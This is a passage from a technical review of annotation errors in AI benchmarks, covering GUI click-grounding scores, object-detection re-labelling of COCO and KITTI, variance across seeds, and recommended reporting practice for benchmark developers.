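The shares exclude the unclear cases. Two independent reviewers judged 60 of the clicks and agreed with each other on all but one. *ConClick*, another 2026 study, used a vision-language model as the judge and found a broadly similar result, putting the share of valid alternatives at no more than 6%.

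Web pages differ from other screens in this respect because web designers often attach the same link to a picture, a title and a menu entry, whereas a button in a phone or desktop program usually has one clickable area. A benchmark of desktop software such as ScreenSpot-Pro should therefore have much less of this problem.

Stronger models also had a higher share of correct clicks among those rejected. Of the rejected clicks made by the three 7–8B models, 20.6% were correct, compared with 2.9% of those made only by the eight smaller models. As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so correct clicks make up a larger share of its rejected ones. The comparison covers few distinct models, since the smaller ones are all versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

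The researchers corrected each model's score by adding back the estimated share of its misses that were actually correct. GTA1-7B scored 93.4%, so it missed the box on 6.6% of questions. Of its 30 misses with a clear verdict, 8 (26.7%) were correct. The correction is therefore 6.6 × 0.267 = 1.8 points, which raises the score to 95.2%. For the other models, the correction ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points. The estimates are rough because there were so few misses per model, and the interval for GTA1-7B runs from 94.1% to 96.3%.

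The audit also found five questions in ScreenSpot-v2 that probably still have annotation problems. In one, the instruction is to switch the temperature display to Fahrenheit, but the box is on "Notifications". Yuan and colleagues counted clicks on these questions as errors, so the correction covers the scoring rule but not the remaining label errors.

### Differences of about one point

A correction of up to 1.8 points can be larger than the gap between competing models. In 58 comparisons on ScreenSpot-v2 collected by Yuan and colleagues, the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier model of the same size was 1.15 points.

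Two other sources of error are this large. The first is the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the answers the model samples. The researchers trained the same 3B model three times with each of two reward rules. Scores differed between seeds by up to 1.3 points with one rule and up to 2.6 points with the other. The second rule appeared significantly better than the first with one seed and significantly worse with another. A significance test on a single pair of runs provides evidence about those two trained models but very little about the methods. None of the 29 papers the researchers surveyed reported how much ScreenSpot-v2 scores varied between training runs.

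The second is the limited number of questions. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of two models answers correctly, and n is the number of questions, the 95% interval for a small difference between the models is roughly

± 1.96 √(d / n)

GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B disagree in this way on 8.0% of the 1,272 questions, so the interval is about ±1.5 points. Their scores differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them. The test would need about 2,300 questions for a gap of 1.15 points to exceed the interval at the same level of disagreement.

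Using more seeds and more questions reduces both kinds of chance variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of the scoring rule, which lowers every model's score, some more than others. UI-Venus leads GTA1-7B by 2.9 points under box scoring and by 1.7 points after the correction. The order of three pairs of models reversed, but the corrections are too uncertain to tell which order is right.

The average gains of 1.9 and 2.4 points from cleaning interface data are in the same range as these effects, although the 2.4-point gain appeared consistently across eight pairs of training runs.

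### The corrected rule as a training reward

If box scoring rejects correct clicks, a GRPO reward based on boxes should do so too. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this harms training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 examples from Gitea with each of two rewards. The first accepted only clicks in the annotated box, and the second also accepted clicks in the boxes of elements with the same outcome. About a fifth of the examples had such an element. The table gives averages over three seeds.

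| Reward | Gitea, new layouts | Oscar | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Annotated box | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Any box with the same outcome | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

(The researchers scored the first two tests by outcome and the last two by box.)

The corrected reward did not consistently improve scores. The two rewards' average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other on every test, and which reward did better varied from seed to seed.

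This result fits the theory of reward error. On held-out Gitea examples with identical copies, every trained model reached the right outcome but clicked the annotated copy only 27–29% of the time. A box reward would therefore reject about 72% of correct clicks on such examples. With few false positives, J is still positive, at about 0.28, so learning should be slower but go in the right direction. The errors also don't consistently favor one copy, because each copy of a link could become a separate example with its own box.

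The original model also had little room to improve, since it already reached the right outcome on 92% of those held-out examples. A larger model, a longer run or a task with several steps might benefit more from the extra credit. So far, the evidence supports changing how benchmarks score clicks, but not rebuilding training rewards.

### Objects that nobody labelled

Missing boxes elsewhere in the image don't affect tests with one target per question, but they strongly affect tests that require finding every object, because correctly detecting an unlabelled object counts as a false positive. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this by re-annotating four standard photo collections: COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday scenes, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which show streets.

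The relabeling was split into small tasks. Annotators first marked every possible object of a given class with a point, in three rounds, so that later annotators could add what earlier ones had missed. Others drew a tight box around each marked object. At least 11 people then chose a class for each box, and the share of votes for each class became the box's label. Experts removed duplicates. To measure completeness, they also searched 500 or 600 images from each collection for objects that the old and new labels had missed.

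| Collection | Original boxes | New boxes | Increase | Missed by original labels | Missed by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 9% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The figures for COCO seem inconsistent, because if the original labels missed only 13% of the objects, complete labels would add about 15% more boxes, not 40%. A likely explanation is that COCO's original labels sometimes put one box around a group, such as a crowd, while the new labels box each member. KITTI similarly marks some regions as "don't care" and leaves the objects there unlabelled. Much of the increase in these two datasets therefore reflects a different annotation convention rather than carelessness.

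Missing boxes were the most common error in all four collections when the researchers counted every object. COCO had 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 misplaced ones and 254 with the wrong class. But many of the missing objects were small or hard to identify. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear, COCO had 2,685 missing boxes and 3,497 misplaced ones. Misplaced boxes were also more common than missing ones in KITTI and Pascal VOC under this stricter count.

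The researchers then tested six object detectors against both sets of labels. They scored each detector by average precision, which combines precision and recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
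| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The rankings are largely stable on Pascal VOC and on COCO, where only neighbours swap places. Penquitt and colleagues describe them as largely stable overall, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first. The three detectors that had led on KITTI were fine-tuned on its original labels. They lost 39 to 51 points, probably because they had learned to ignore the kinds of object that those labels leave out. Correcting the ICDAR-2013 tables instead raised the model's score, because the test then followed the convention that the model had learned.

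Rankings are therefore most reliable when all the models have learned from similar labels. If only some models have trained on a benchmark's own training set, a change in the labels can reverse their ranking.

### Automatic detection finds about half the errors

Re-annotating a test set with 11 votes per object is expensive, so a program that could find the errors would help. Such programs usually compare the labels with a detector's predictions and flag disagreements for a person to check. Most evaluations of these programs use errors that researchers added deliberately, but Penquitt and colleagues could test three programs on real errors.

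A simple baseline had a higher F1 than all three specialised methods on each of the four collections. It ranks the detector's boxes that match no label by the detector's confidence. On COCO it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its flags were right. Since COCO had about 24,200 errors, a person would have to check roughly 33,000 flags and would still miss about half the errors.

Checking every unmatched prediction would find 98% of the errors in COCO, but only about one in 48 of those predictions would point to an actual error. The test was also lenient about position, since a prediction counted as correct even if its IoU with the error was as low as 0.1.

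These results come from photographs, and interfaces may be easier because buttons have sharper edges than distant pedestrians. Still, filters such as the one in *GTA1* also rely on disagreement with a detector, so a dataset that passes one may still contain many errors.

### Where people disagree

Human annotators, the usual standard for correct labels, don't always agree on where a box should go. In *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé et al., 2026), trained annotators marked the parts of a document page that support the answer to a question. When two or three people marked the same page, their marked areas had an average IoU of only 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.60. They usually agreed on the relevant content, but some boxed a single figure and others boxed the whole table around it.

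The two averages also show that agreement varied widely. If every pair of annotators had an IoU of 0.50, the average F1 would be 0.67. The actual average F1 is lower, which means that some pairs agreed almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

A model that behaved like a typical annotator would often fail a threshold of 0.5 on this task. Loison and colleagues therefore compare each model's boxes with those of each annotator and keep the best score. The models still did poorly, with an F1 of 0.09 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Pro. They drew no box on about 60% of the pages that people had marked, so disagreement between annotators explains little of the gap.

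Marking evidence is more subjective than boxing a button. People agree much more often when choosing between named elements. In *GUI-Primitives*, five annotators judged which of two elements an instruction referred to, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for judging whether the instruction was clear.

Agreement can also be misleading if people see a suggested answer first. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators some objects with a proposed class and some without. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class's share of the votes was 16.8 points higher when annotators saw the proposal. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 7.2 points. Some errors are therefore likely to survive when people check labels by approving a model's output.

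### Checks before release

Benchmark developers can prevent many errors while collecting the data. For *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), people with at least five years' experience of each program recorded tasks during their normal work. A shortcut key froze the screen so that they could draw the box and write the instruction immediately rather than later from memory. At least two annotators reviewed each example, rewrote ambiguous instructions so that only one target fit, and trimmed the box to the area that responds to a click.

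Precise boxes are especially important here because the average target covers only 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. Trimming the boxes prevents false credit for clicks on an unresponsive margin. It doesn't prevent the opposite error, in which a model clicks a second element that does the same thing and is marked wrong. Reviewers can catch that error only if they look for such elements.

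*GUI-Primitives* had annotators check 196 of its 994 examples, and they found 11 (5.6%) with unclear instructions. If the other 798 examples are similar, about 25 to 80 of them are also faulty. The ranking of the models was the same on the checked examples as on the full set, so these errors probably don't affect the paper's main conclusions.

The benchmark also tests whether a model uses the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% with the original screenshot, 14.8% with a different one and 6.5% with a blank one. A high score with a blank image would have meant that the model could guess the answers from the instructions or the usual positions of targets.

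The researchers also checked the scoring program. Some commercial services shrink large screenshots before the model sees them, so the model's coordinates refer to a smaller image. In a test on ScreenSpot-Pro, the researchers had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without that step, the benchmark would have recorded many correct clicks as errors.

### What a benchmark should report

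The most useful figure missing from most benchmarks is the error rate of their labels, measured on a random sample by people who didn't create the labels. The sample doesn't have to be large. If the error rate is near 6%, checking 540 examples estimates it to within about 2 points. Users can then judge whether the labels are accurate enough to compare their models. An error rate of 3% matters little when comparing models that score 30% and 50%, but it could account for most of the remaining errors of a model that scores 96%.

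Developers should look for alternative answers at the same time. For web pages, they can store the boxes of equivalent elements with each question and publish accuracy with and without them. For tables, they can list the structures that count as correct. If a model's lead disappears when these alternatives are accepted, the lead came from choosing the same option as the annotator.

Tests that require boxes should come with the rule for drawing them and the score that one annotator would get against another. That score shows which IoU thresholds are meaningful. Tests that require a model to find every object also need an estimate of how many objects are missing from the labels, split by size, because many of the missing objects are small.

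Papers that compare training methods should report results from at least three random seeds and a paired confidence interval for each difference. Yuan and colleagues trained each of their 3B models in about an hour on eight consumer graphics cards, so three runs are practical at that scale. Three runs may not be practical for a very large model, in which case a one-point gain from a single run should count as a tie.

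Finally, each score should come with the test set version, the image size the model received and the program that converted its coordinates. Publishing the raw predictions is better still, because other researchers can then rescore them when someone corrects a label or changes the scoring rule. Yuan and colleagues could audit 11 models without rerunning any of them because they had kept every click.
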